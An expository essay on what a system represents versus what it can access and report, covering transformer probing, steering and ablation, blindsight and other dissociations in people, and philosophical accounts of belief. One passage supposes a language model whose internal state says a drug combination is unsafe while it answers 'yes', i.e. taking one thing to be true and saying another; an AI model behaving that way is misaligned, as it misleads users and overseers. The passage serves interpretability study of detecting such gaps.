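# What a system represents and what it can access and report, and the limits of reading beliefs from internal states

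## What do representing, accessing and reporting mean?

A system represents a fact when some state inside it carries information about that fact and is suited to guide what the system does about it. The system can access the fact when its other processes can use that information for reasoning, controlling behaviour or speech. It reports the fact when it states it. In everyday life the three mostly occur together. For example, someone who sees rain can say that it is raining, conclude that the washing will get wet, and take an umbrella. But in both people and machines, some can occur without the others. The extent to which this happens has become a practical question with large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers can inspect and alter the numbers such a model computes, and some hope to learn from those numbers what the model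 takes to be true.

### Present, decodable, used, reportable

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024). The usual measure of this is mutual information, which Yetman (2025) writes in *Representation in large language models* as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the average surprise in learning X, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. If it rains on half of all days, learning today's weather gives one bit of information. A barometer that is always right leaves no surprise, so it carries the full bit, while one stuck on "fair" carries no information about the weather.

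The presence of information in this sense is weak evidence of what a network has worked out. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) showed, under a mild assumption, that the vectors a language network computes for a sentence contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Information can also be present in a form that hardly anyone can extract. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, but few readers will see that they are 83 and 97.

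Information in a system can be present, decodable, used or reportable, and these are distinct properties. Information about something is present when the system's states reduce uncertainty about that thing. It is decodable when an outside observer has a method that recovers it from those states. The system uses it when it has a causal effect on what the system later computes or does, which an experimenter can show by changing it. It is reportable when the system can state it on request. Whatever is decodable or used must be present, and a system that reports something uses it at least in making the report. Few other inferences among the four hold. For example, an observer may decode information that the system doesn't use, or miss information that it does.

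Where representation begins on this scale depends partly on how the word is defined. In machine learning it often covers any internal state, but Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets this usage aside because it explains nothing about behaviour. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour towards the feature that still works when circumstances change slightly, and the state helps cause that behaviour. For example, a paper map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had in stock. Its owner uses the map to navigate the streets but not to do anything about the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

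Harding also requires that the state could be wrong, because much of the interest in representations lies in explaining mistakes. For example, a model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. Yetman leaves this condition out because accuracy and success do not always go together. A map that gets the highways right and everything else wrong still works perfectly well for a driver who stays on the highways. More important here, neither account requires that the system be able to introspect on its representations or put them into words.

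### Access for what, and reports of what

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known account of access. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), he separated experience, or what it is like to be in a state, from "access-consciousness". A state is access-conscious when a representation of its content is poised to serve as a premise in reasoning and to rationally control action and speech. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads "poised" as naming a kind of disposition, so the content need not be in use at the time.

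Block gives speech the least weight of the three. He wants to allow that chimpanzees have access without language, though he grants that reportability is often the best practical guide. He says that "access comes in various degrees and kinds", and admits that he draws the line where it suits his argument. His line excludes, for instance, the guesses of people with damage to the visual cortex who deny seeing an object but correctly guess where it is. Someone with other purposes could count those guesses as a weak form of access. A claim that a system "has access" to something is therefore not very informative unless it specifies whether the access is for report, for reasoning or for the control of behaviour.

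Reports also come in two kinds. A speaker who says "It is raining" reports a content, while one who says "I am thinking of rain" reports holding that content. A talking thermometer can produce only the first kind, such as "nineteen degrees." A language model can produce both, but its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, so it could produce "I am thinking of rain" by imitation, whatever its internal state. To count as a report of that state, the sentence should change when the state changes.

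### How a transformer turns text into activations

Most large language models today are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a fixed series of steps. The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026). The network then converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

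A layer does two things. Its attention part lets each position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, which is how the word "it" can pick up information about the noun it stands for. Its other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there, so that, leaving out some rescaling, each step has the form

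new h = old h + (what this part computed).

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Later papers credit this view of the network to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that all the components share. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

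Because layers add to the stream, what layer 5 writes there may still be present at layer 20, whether or not any later layer uses it. The stream is also too large to read by eye. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, which makes about thirteen million numbers for a passage of a hundred tokens.

### Reading activations and changing them

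A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. Yetman gives the example of a network that translates between English and French. An experimenter who wants to know whether its first layer carries information about the language of the input records that layer's activations for many sentences, labels each one "English" or "French", and trains the probe on the pairs. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the information is decodable. In the linear version, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses, the probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

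P(property present) = σ(x · w).

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because a different probe might have found what this one missed. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information.

To find that out, experimenters intervene by changing an activation partway through the computation and letting the remaining layers run. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v, so the activation h becomes h + αv. Ablation removes the component along a direction. If u is a direction of length one, h becomes h − (h · u)u. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies the same operation to several directions at once. Swapping exchanges the amounts along two directions, so an activation with five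 units of "rain" and one of "snow" ends up with one of "rain" and five of "snow" and is otherwise unchanged. Activation patching replaces the activation with the one the model had on a different input.

In a 2023 experiment that Yetman recounts, Neel Nanda and colleagues combined a probe with steering. They studied Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. They trained a linear probe to read from the network's activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty. By itself, the probe showed only that the board was decodable. They then added a vector that flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

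### A system with three values

The differences are easier to see in a much smaller system. Suppose a system copies out a text and answers questions about it, and its internal state is just three numbers, a, b and c. The number a is 1 if the text is French and 0 if it is English, b counts the characters in the current line, and c counts the commas so far. When asked for the language, the system answers "French" if a is above one half and "English" otherwise. At the end of each word, it starts a new line if b is 40 or more. It has no rule for using b or c to answer questions, so it always answers 30 when asked for the number of characters and 2 when asked for the number of commas.

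Now let the state be (1, 42, 2). A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) recovers a, one with (0, 1, 0) recovers b, and one with (0, 0, 1) recovers c, all without error. The three values are equally recoverable by probing, but setting each to zero in turn reveals differences between them.

| State | Language? | New line? | Characters? | Commas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 42, 2), unaltered | "French" | yes | "30" | "2" |
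| (0, 42, 2), a set to zero | "English" | yes | "30" | "2" |
| (1, 0, 2), b set to zero | "French" | no | "30" | "2" |
| (1, 42, 0), c set to zero | "French" | yes | "30" | "2" |

The system uses a and b but not c. It can report a but not b, since it gives the wrong number of characters even though it uses the right number to break the line. Its answer about commas happens to be correct in the unaltered state, but the answer stays at 2 when c goes to zero, so it is not a report of c. Someone who checked only whether the answers were true would have wrongly concluded that the system could report c.

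The table doesn't cover reasoning. Suppose the system also had a rule for giving a greeting in the text's language, and its greeting changed from "bonjour" to "hello" when a went to zero. Then a would be available for a simple inference as well as for a direct answer. But the system still couldn't report on itself by stating that it had classed the text as French.

Zeroing a number can fail to show whether the system uses it. If the state had been (0, 12, 5), zeroing a would have changed nothing because a was already zero, and zeroing b would have changed nothing because a line of 12 characters is not due for a break. Adding 30 to b would have revealed its role. Redundancy can also hide a number's role. If the system kept two copies of b and broke the line when either reached 40, zeroing one copy would have no effect even though both were in use. Yetman raises this problem for real networks,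 where such redundancy is common, and suggests running the model again on the same input with different parts altered.

Real networks also seldom store each value in its own slot. Suppose that the system stored b and c as their sum and their difference, 44 and 40, so that neither stored number equals b or c. A probe with weights (½, ½) still gets 42 for b, and one with weights (½, −½) still gets 2 for c. To ablate b, the experimenter subtracts 42 from both numbers, which leaves 2 and −2, and the probe for c still reads 2. Zeroing the first stored number instead would have corrupted both values. Researchers say that a network holds a value along a direction when the value is stored in a combination of numbers like this.

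Something similar to b occurs in Anthropic's Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model asked for a character count answered 46, but it answered 65 after the experimenters swapped its representations of numbers in the forties for ones in the sixties. The same swap did not move the model's line breaks when it was continuing the passage. Apparently the count the model could state and the count that governed its line breaks did not depend on the same internal states.

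### What a model says and what it takes to be true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. On one influential view in that survey, a believer must not only store a representation but also use it, or be apt to use it, in inference and in deciding what to do. Much of the appeal of examining a model's internal states is that its statements are uncertain evidence of belief, since they also depend on how someone phrased the question and what sort of answer its training rewarded.

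But a probe shows only that information can be decoded from a model's activations. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether two medicines are safe together, while a probe on its activations reads "unsafe". The probe may have found something like c, a residue of warnings in the training text that no later layer uses, in which case nothing here should be called a belief. Or the state may work like b, with no effect on the answer but some effect on how many cautions the model adds when it drafts a patient leaflet. Whether that is enough for belief is disputed. Or the model may answer "unsafe" when the question is worded differently, and rely on that answer when working out a dose, but something in this particular prompt overrode it. That would come closest to a model that takes one thing to be true and says another. The probe's reading would be the same in all three cases. To tell them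 apart, an experimenter has to change the state and see which answers, inferences and actions change with it.

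## Do people carry information that they cannot report?

Researchers can rarely change one state in a person's brain and watch what follows, so most of the human evidence comes from giving one person two tests that depend on the same information. In one, the person reports what they see or recognise. They need the information to pass the other, but don't have to acknowledge having it. Someone who fails the first test and passes the second has information that they can use but cannot report. Weiskrantz (1996) wrote in *Blindsight revisited* that researchers had found this pattern in virtually every syndrome that neuropsychologists study. The best-known example is blindsight.

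### Guessing right in a blind field

Signals from the eyes reach the rest of the cortex mainly through the primary visual cortex. People who lose it on one side report that they are blind in the opposite half of the visual field. In 1974 Weiskrantz and his colleagues published tests of D.B., who had damage on the right and said he saw nothing to his left. They flashed lights in the blind region and asked him to guess where the lights were. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* recounts that his eye movements matched the positions only weakly, but he pointed to them well with a finger, especially when the lights were large. He could also distinguish an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance.

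Much later, Trevethan and colleagues showed D.B. 100 faint stimuli, mixed at random between his blind and sighted fields. He was right 84 percent of the time in the blind field but only 50 percent in the sighted field, according to Scientific American's *Blindsight*. He said "No problem, I'm just guessing" about the blind side, but found the sighted side hard work.

G.Y., the most studied patient, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a road accident at the age of eight. Weiskrantz gave him two keys to report which direction a spot had moved, and told him to guess if he didn't know. Two other keys were for reporting whether he had had any experience of the spot, however slight. As the contrast fell, G.Y. reported awareness of the spot much less often, but his answers about direction stayed accurate. When the spot moved slowly, he reported no awareness of it and still judged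 its direction well.

When a patient with blindsight correctly guesses that a line is horizontal, the guess is a report in one sense, since it is a true statement about the line. But these patients guess only when someone insists, and they don't think they know the answer. Blindsight therefore leaves them able to use visual information for pointing and forced choices, but removes most unprompted reports of that information, as well as reports of seeing the stimulus.

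Blindsight also seems to limit how people can reason with visual information. G.Y. could apparently use information from his blind field to pick a location but not to rule one out. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, describes a task in which Persaud and Cowey asked him where a pattern had *not* appeared. As the contrast rose, he improved in his sighted field but got worse in his blind field, where at high contrast he wrongly chose the pattern's actual location 62 percent of the time. When they asked for the actual location, he chose it 64 percent of the time.

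Only a minority of patients with this kind of damage show blindsight. Early critics suspected that these patients were detecting light that strayed into their sighted field. Weiskrantz tested this by shining a light on the optic disc, the natural blind spot in every eye. Patients detected the light in the blind field around the disc but not on the disc itself, so it was not straying into the sighted field. Other critics suspected that patients were using surviving islands of visual cortex. These may explain some cases, but scans and eye-tracking tests found none in G.Y. apart from a spared region that serves the centre of his gaze.

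### A cautious "yes"

Phillips accepts that the patients guess well. He argues that they consciously see the stimuli, but so poorly and strangely that they are unwilling to call it seeing. He uses signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell whether a stimulus is present from how much evidence they require before they say "yes".

Suppose each look at a screen produces an internal signal whose strength varies. The strength averages 0 without a light and 2 with a faint light, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The observer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 2. The observer answers "yes" to "Was there a light?" only when the signal exceeds a criterion k. The probability of a "yes" is then 1 − Φ(k − 2) with a light and 1 − Φ(k) with a blank screen, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal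 distribution below z.

In a forced-choice test, the light appears in one of two intervals and the observer picks the one with the stronger signal, so no criterion is needed. The observer is right with probability Φ(2/√2), or 92 percent.

| Criterion k | "Yes" to a light | "Yes" to a blank | Right in forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 92% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 92% |

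All three observers have the same information, but the third answers no to about five lights in six. G.Y. resembles the third observer at least in the criterion he uses when he answers yes or no. Azzopardi and Cowey, whose measurements Phillips cites, found that this criterion was about two standard deviations above neutral, while his criterion in forced choice was roughly neutral. Neutral is 1 in the table, so his yes-or-no criterion is about 3, which is the bottom row.

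Wording also affects what G.Y. reports. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white stimulus at many places in his blind field. He almost never responded when told to press a key if he *saw* something, but he responded across large parts of the field when told to press if he was *aware* of something. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, also concluded that another patient, G.R., was not relying on unconscious vision. Phillips can also explain the "not" task. G.Y. may have picked the stronger signal as usual and switched only when he thought he saw the pattern, which would be rare with a high criterion.

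Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that awareness of *something* cannot explain how a patient knows which way a line is tilted. They also cite an experiment in which researchers weakened the stimuli on G.Y.'s sighted side until he was equally accurate on both sides. He still reported awareness on 43 percent of trials on the sighted side and 3 percent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet on his blind-side answers, so general caution is an unlikely explanation. But his high bets were a poorer guide to which of those answers were right. Phillips responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that equal accuracy doesn't require similar experiences. A colour-blind driver, for example, can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop. If the two sides look different to G.Y., he may apply different criteria to them.

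G.Y. was more sensitive to still images in forced choice than his yes-or-no answers predicted, even after Azzopardi and Cowey allowed for his criterion. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two monkeys with damage to the same area. A high but fixed criterion can't produce this gap, but one that drifts from trial to trial can, because drift makes yes-or-no sensitivity look lower than it is. Phillips adopts this explanation. Michel and Lau ask why the criterion should drift for still images but not for moving ones, which G.Y. is sometimes aware of. They suggest that it drifts because he has no experience of the still images to anchor it.

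They also argue that some criteria are perceptual rather than policies about answering. Neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is around, but people don't have a faint experience of an elephant each time. People may experience nothing when activity is below a certain level, whatever they have decided to say. Signal detection theory alone can't distinguish such a perceptual criterion from a reluctance to say "yes".

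The argument about experience is unresolved, but on both accounts G.Y.'s ordinary answers greatly understate the information he can use. The accounts differ on whether he would report more of it if asked a better question, so a denial is weak evidence that someone could not have reported the content.

### People who fail the forced choice too

The evidence from face recognition is important because a cautious criterion for reporting doesn't explain why someone would do badly when they have to choose. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise familiar faces, though they may know the same people by their voices. In *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia* (1984), a patient looked at photographs of celebrities and of his own family, and then at five names for each, one of them correct. His choices were no better than chance. But the correct names could be identified far more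 accurately from changes in his skin's electrical conductance, which rises with slight sweating.

Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio reported a similar result in *Knowledge without awareness* (1985). Their two patients had frequent, large skin responses to the faces of people they had once known, but not to the faces of strangers. The patients' brains had kept enough information about familiarity to affect their sweat glands, but the patients could no longer report it. The first patient could not even use the information his skin responses revealed to choose a name. An experimenter could decode the information using electrodes, but that doesn't show that the patients could reason with it or act on it.

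Tranel and Damasio, in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, described four patients with damage low in the frontal lobes who recognised familiar faces normally but whose skin responses did not distinguish familiar faces from unfamiliar ones. The skin response and recognition therefore seem to depend on separate, parallel processes. Tranel and Damasio had at first taken the response to reflect an early step in ordinary recognition, but if it were only a weak or early form of recognition, it should not disappear while recognition remains intact.

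The case of D.F. is even harder to explain by caution. In 1988, carbon monoxide from a poorly vented water heater damaged her brain, and she could no longer recognise objects by their shape, though she could still see colours and textures. When experimenters asked her to hold a card at the same angle as a slot in front of her, she performed almost randomly. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the right angle, as the Royal Society of Biology's *Unconscious Vision* describes. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, concluded that the brain uses different pathways to perceive an object's shape and to guide the hand towards it.

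D.F. shows the same split when she grasps objects. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reviews two decades of tests with blocks that had the same surface area but different widths. D.F. could not tell the blocks apart, and she was at chance when she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb. When she reached out to pick up the same block, her finger and thumb opened in proportion to its width. She therefore has access to the width for controlling her reach, but not for judging it or showing it to someone else, and a problem with speech or with moving her fingers would not explain this difference.

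This access is brief. Two seconds after the experimenters removed the block, her grip no longer matched its width when they asked her to show how she would have picked it up. Healthy people can still match the width after thirty seconds. Her memory was not at fault, because she opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry, and she could show how wide five centimetres is with her eyes closed.

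Thomas Schenk suggested that D.F. was relying on touch to correct her grip. He had her reach for a block she saw in a mirror, with no real block behind it, and her grip stopped matching the width. Whitwell and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real block of constant width behind the mirror. She could not learn the width she saw from touch, but her grip matched it well. Milner and Goodale, who proposed the two-pathway theory, had a stake in this result. Independent researchers have also found that her posting is slightly worse than that of healthy people her age, and later scans show damage in both pathways. But the gap between her grasping and her judgements is much larger than any in the comparison groups.

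Healthy people show a weaker version of this. In *Imaging unconscious semantic priming*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (1998) asked people to press one key if a number was above five and another if it was below. Before each number, they flashed another for 43 milliseconds, between strings of random letters that made it almost impossible to see. People responded a little faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five as the visible one. Brain recordings showed that people had begun to prepare a hand to respond to the hidden number, but they did no better than chance when asked to detect it.

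Naccache and Dehaene (2001) found the effect even with hidden numbers that had never been visible targets. This is evidence against the possibility, raised by sceptics, that people had simply learned to link each number to a key because the same numbers had appeared in both hidden and visible form. Masking seems to stop people from reporting a number while still letting them use it to prepare a response, and perhaps to classify it by meaning in simple ways. But a short test can miss slight awareness, so chance performance doesn't prove that people saw nothing.

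### More letters than anyone can name

In all these cases people cannot report the information on request, but George Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, found a different kind of limit. He flashed a grid of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could name four or five of the twelve, though they often said they had seen more. When he played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters disappeared to tell them which row to report, they could name about three of the four letters in that row. They could not have known which row he would ask for, so about three letters in each row, or nine in all, must have been available when the tone sounded. The advantage disappeared if the tone came a second later.

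Block takes this as support for the view that people experience more than they can access. On his reading, people experience the particular shapes of nearly all the letters but have the capacity to report only a few. His opponents think that a brief visual store held the unreported letters, that people used the tone to select a row from it, and that they experienced the other rows only vaguely. De Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider (2009) tested this by putting false letters in the rows that people did not have to report. People still felt that they had seen only real letters. So the impression of having seen everything can include details that were never there, though this doesn't settle how much people experience.

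The answer also depends on what "access" means. If access is a disposition, as on Stoljar's reading, each letter in the store was accessible for report, because the viewer would have reported it after the right tone, but the twelve letters were not accessible together. D.F.'s case is very different, because no cue is known to enable her to report the block's width.

### Global neuronal workspace theory

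In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed an influential explanation of why people can report only some of the information they carry. In his account, many specialised processes work in parallel in the mind without awareness, and a "global workspace" with a small capacity makes selected information available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed this into a theory of the brain.

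Suppose someone glimpses the number 7. Visual areas work out its shape, and other areas may work out that it is more than five. This local processing can affect a response even if nothing further happens. Some of these local states help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves, and Stephen Stich called such states subdoxastic. The 7 then competes with whatever else is active, because the workspace can hold very little at once. If its signal is strong enough and attention favours it, neurons with long-range connections, many of them in the frontal and parietal lobes, begin to excite one another and the visual areas. The activity suddenly becomes self-sustaining, a change that Dehaene and his colleagues call ignition. Ignition broadcasts the 7, making it available to the systems for speech, memory and planning at the same time.

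On this theory, a masked number goes through local processing but fades before ignition. Letters in Sperling's other rows may be strong enough to ignite but lose the competition. Ignition should also be abrupt, and there is some evidence of this. When Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) gradually lengthened the gap between a number and its mask, the early visual responses changed gradually. Activity after about a quarter of a second was widespread and rose much more sharply, as did how often people reported seeing the number.

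But some of that late activity may come from preparing to report rather than from whatever makes report possible. The Cogitate Consortium (2025), which included advocates of rival theories, agreed on predictions in advance and tested them on 256 participants. The theory's advocates had predicted another ignition when an image disappeared, but the researchers mostly did not find it. They also found little trace in the prefrontal cortex of some features that participants consciously saw. These results count against specific claims about the brain more than against the general idea of a shared, limited store. Anthropic's researchers have since borrowed that idea to describe some representations in language models.

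### Reasons that were not the causes

People can also make the opposite error and confidently report something that was not there. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They tended to explain that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

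Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their behaviour, they often infer a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, rather than observe the real one. They found that people who had only read about a situation often gave the same explanations as those who had been in it. In their study of shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings, someone who said that the last pair felt softer may have been telling the truth about how it felt, even if they were wrong about why it seemed better.

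Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) designed an experiment in which some explanations people gave for their choices were demonstrably wrong. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to swap in the rejected one. People noticed on at most about a quarter of these trials. On the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, a failure the researchers named choice blindness. One man said he had picked a woman because he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually picked was not wearing any.

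The earrings could not have caused his choice. The researchers found little difference between explanations from swapped and ordinary trials in how certain, emotional or detailed they were. People may therefore put together their explanations in much the same way in both kinds of trial. But true and invented explanations can sound alike, so the comparison cannot show how many of the ordinary ones were wrong.

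## Must a state be accessible to count as a belief?

D.F.'s brain represented the width of the block she reached for, yet few people would say she believed the block was that wide. Stich (1978) tried to explain this kind of reluctance in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. He argued that people can normally report their beliefs and draw conclusions from them on almost any subject, but can do neither with states like D.F.'s.

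Everyday cases can be harder to classify. Suppose Nadia knows at once that "mariposa" means butterfly when she reads it, but can't recall the word when she needs the Spanish for "butterfly". While she is trying to recall it, does she believe that the word is "mariposa"? The answer depends on what a belief is and which kind of access matters.

### Stich's three examples

People who have never studied grammar can learn from a few examples to sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They do this very consistently, but they can't explain how they know that a sentence is grammatical. Stich supposes that they rely on stored information about their language. For simplicity he treats this information as a set of rules, though he suspects that it takes some other form. The idea that speakers internally represent such rules is widely accepted, according to the Internet Encyclopedia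 of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, but it has critics.

In another example, from depth perception, Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, the pattern looked flat. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to lie in front of or behind the rest. Viewers believed that some dots looked nearer but could not say why. Their visual systems must have measured the mismatch between the two eyes' images (binocular disparity).

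Stich also describes experiments by E. H. Hess, in which men compared two almost identical photographs of the same woman. The men found her more attractive in the one where Hess had enlarged her pupils, but they could not explain why, and generally could not point to any difference between the photographs.

In all these cases, a state that carries information helps to produce a belief. Stich admits that he has given no argument that such states are not beliefs themselves. He thinks this is intuitively obvious, and he argues about what explains the intuition.

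### Report and inference

Part of Stich's explanation is that people can access their beliefs. If someone asks a normal, cooperative adult whether something she believes is true, she will generally say that it is. She can also say that she believes it. Stich treats these as separate abilities because toddlers can often agree with a statement but cannot answer the question "Do you believe that?" Even if an adult is paralysed or wants to mislead her questioner, being asked whether the statement is true will usually bring the belief to mind. Asking people about binocular disparity has no such effect. They are aware that some dots look nearer, but not of the measurements behind that impression.

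Stich's explanation also concerns inference. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose r is a rule of English grammar, and a linguist believes that if r is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes r, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if r is stored only in her language system, she won't draw that conclusion, however fluently she speaks. The stored rule can affect little beyond how she interprets a sentence and whether it sounds right to her.

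There are also many more ways to arrive at a belief. Someone could come to believe that a dot was slightly displaced on her left retina because a scientist told her, or because she read it off an instrument. Neither would put her visual system into the state that represents the displacement.

According to Stich, subdoxastic states have some inferential connections, but far fewer than beliefs do, and those connections lead to a narrow range of beliefs. He doesn't claim that people draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs.

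### Blocked access and no access

Psychoanalysis poses a problem for the requirement of access, because psychoanalysts attribute beliefs to people who sincerely deny having them. Stich has doubts about psychoanalysis, but his account allows for repressed beliefs. He holds that someone who has a belief would generally report it if she were cooperative and attentive and no psychological mechanism were blocking the usual route from belief to report. People might even accept an apparently subdoxastic state as a belief, he thinks, if they had evidence that something was actively blocking access to it. He thinks they would be much more reluctant to accept beliefs that by nature cannot become conscious or be reported.

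Applying this distinction requires deciding whether a change that makes a state reportable has removed an obstacle or created a new connection. The same problem arises with a language model that has learned to withhold an answer, and it is hard to solve even for Hess's photographs. If someone had asked the men about the woman's pupils, some of them might have noticed that one pair was larger. Similarly, a woman may not think of her mother's maiden name until someone asks for it, though she has believed all along that this was the name. Stich thinks the question about the name brings up an existing belief, while the question about the pupils leads the men to form a new one. Block treats blindsight much as Stich treats the pupils, since he holds that the patient cannot reason from the information until he has heard his own guess and believed it.

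Both the name and the pupil size can become reportable after a question, so Stich distinguishes them by their role in inference instead of by access. If one of the men already believed that the woman's earlobes were larger in the retouched photograph, also believing that her pupils were larger might lead him to conclude that several of her features had been enlarged. The subdoxastic state would not lead him to this conclusion unless it first gave rise to a belief about her pupils.

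### Harman's objection

In his 1973 book *Thought*, Gilbert Harman had defended a view that conflicts with Stich's distinction. People judge how far away things are from cues such as texture and overlapping surfaces, and Harman thought it natural to call this inference. On this view, how things look to someone already results from such inferences, so they must start from something earlier, which Harman took to be the stimulation of the retina. He concluded that there was some reason to say that a perceiver believes these stimulations, since the perceiver uses them as people use beliefs in inference.

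Stich agrees that perception may involve inference at every stage, though he thinks only research into how perception and ordinary reasoning work can settle this. But he rejects the assumption that only beliefs can serve as premises. He argues that this disagreement is about more than the word "belief", because psychologists who adopted Harman's usage would still need a separate name for the states that people can report and reason with freely.

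Harman also struggled to say what a perceiver believes when light strikes her retina. She doesn't believe that her retina is being stimulated, since she may never have heard of retinas. Harman suggested that the stimulation represents something that may be impossible to put into words. Stich disagrees. He thinks a sentence such as "this dot is displaced on the left retina" can express the content of a visual state, and that it becomes implausible only when someone puts "she believes that" in front of it.

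### Tacit knowledge and being poised

Gareth Evans reached a similar view by asking what it means for someone to know the theory behind their language. In 1981 he imagined a language with a hundred sentences, each made of one of ten names and one of ten predicates. Every sentence containing "a" is about John, and every sentence containing "F" is about being bald. A theorist could describe what speakers know by listing the meanings of all hundred sentences, or by giving meanings for the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence.

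Evans proposed that people who tacitly know the theory with twenty words have a separate disposition for each word. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, describes these as dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and says the dispositions depend on physical and presumably neural states. The two theories therefore make different predictions about speakers. Someone with a separate disposition for each word who lost the one for "a" would stop understanding ten sentences at once, while someone who had learned each sentence separately could lose just one.

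Evans did not think such dispositions were beliefs, because speakers do not use rational thought to apply the information to what they say. He also argued that it makes no sense to say that a speaker still had the information but made a mistake because she wasn't thinking of the rule. People often say this kind of thing about beliefs, and Nadia may well say later that she knew "mariposa" but couldn't think of it.

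Others disagree about language. Waights Hickman describes a "cognitivist" view on which speakers have real but implicit knowledge of their language that is accessible to reason. If so, a state can have one of the two features Stich associates with belief without the other.

Block's definition of access-consciousness borrows the phrase "inferentially promiscuous" from Stich but picks out a narrower class of states. Block requires a content to be "poised" for use, which means on the verge of being used. Stoljar points out that requiring only a disposition to use the content would be too weak, because almost any belief, intention or perception involves such dispositions. For example, a woman's belief about her mother's maiden name is accessible in Stich's sense for decades, but it is poised for use only occasionally.

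Tyler Burge objected that a content could be poised, meaning ready for any rational use, and still not be conscious. Someone picturing a rainy night in Salisbury might have poised thoughts about philosophy but might not be conscious of them until they came to mind. Partly because of objections like this, Block replaced "poised" with a requirement that the mind actually broadcast the content to its other systems. Neither version of Block's requirement implies that people stop believing things when they stop thinking about them.

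### A word that is hard to recall

The accounts of belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy differ in how much they make belief depend on what is inside a person's head. Representationalists hold that a belief is typically a stored representation, ready for use in inference and planning. In Jerry Fodor's version, this is a sentence in an inner "language of thought", kept in a "belief box". A representationalist would probably say that Nadia has the belief. A single stored sentence could explain both why she understands "mariposa" and why she will recognise it as the word she wanted when someone else says it, even though she can't find it when she starts from the English word. But it is unclear from the box metaphor how often retrieval can fail before the sentence is no longer in the box.

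It also seems possible to believe something without storing it. Most people believe there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven and so on, but they presumably haven't stored a sentence for each number. Representationalists often reply that people implicitly believe whatever they can quickly derive from what they have stored. Speed is a matter of degree, so the boundary of implicit belief is blurred even for those who think beliefs are stored sentences.

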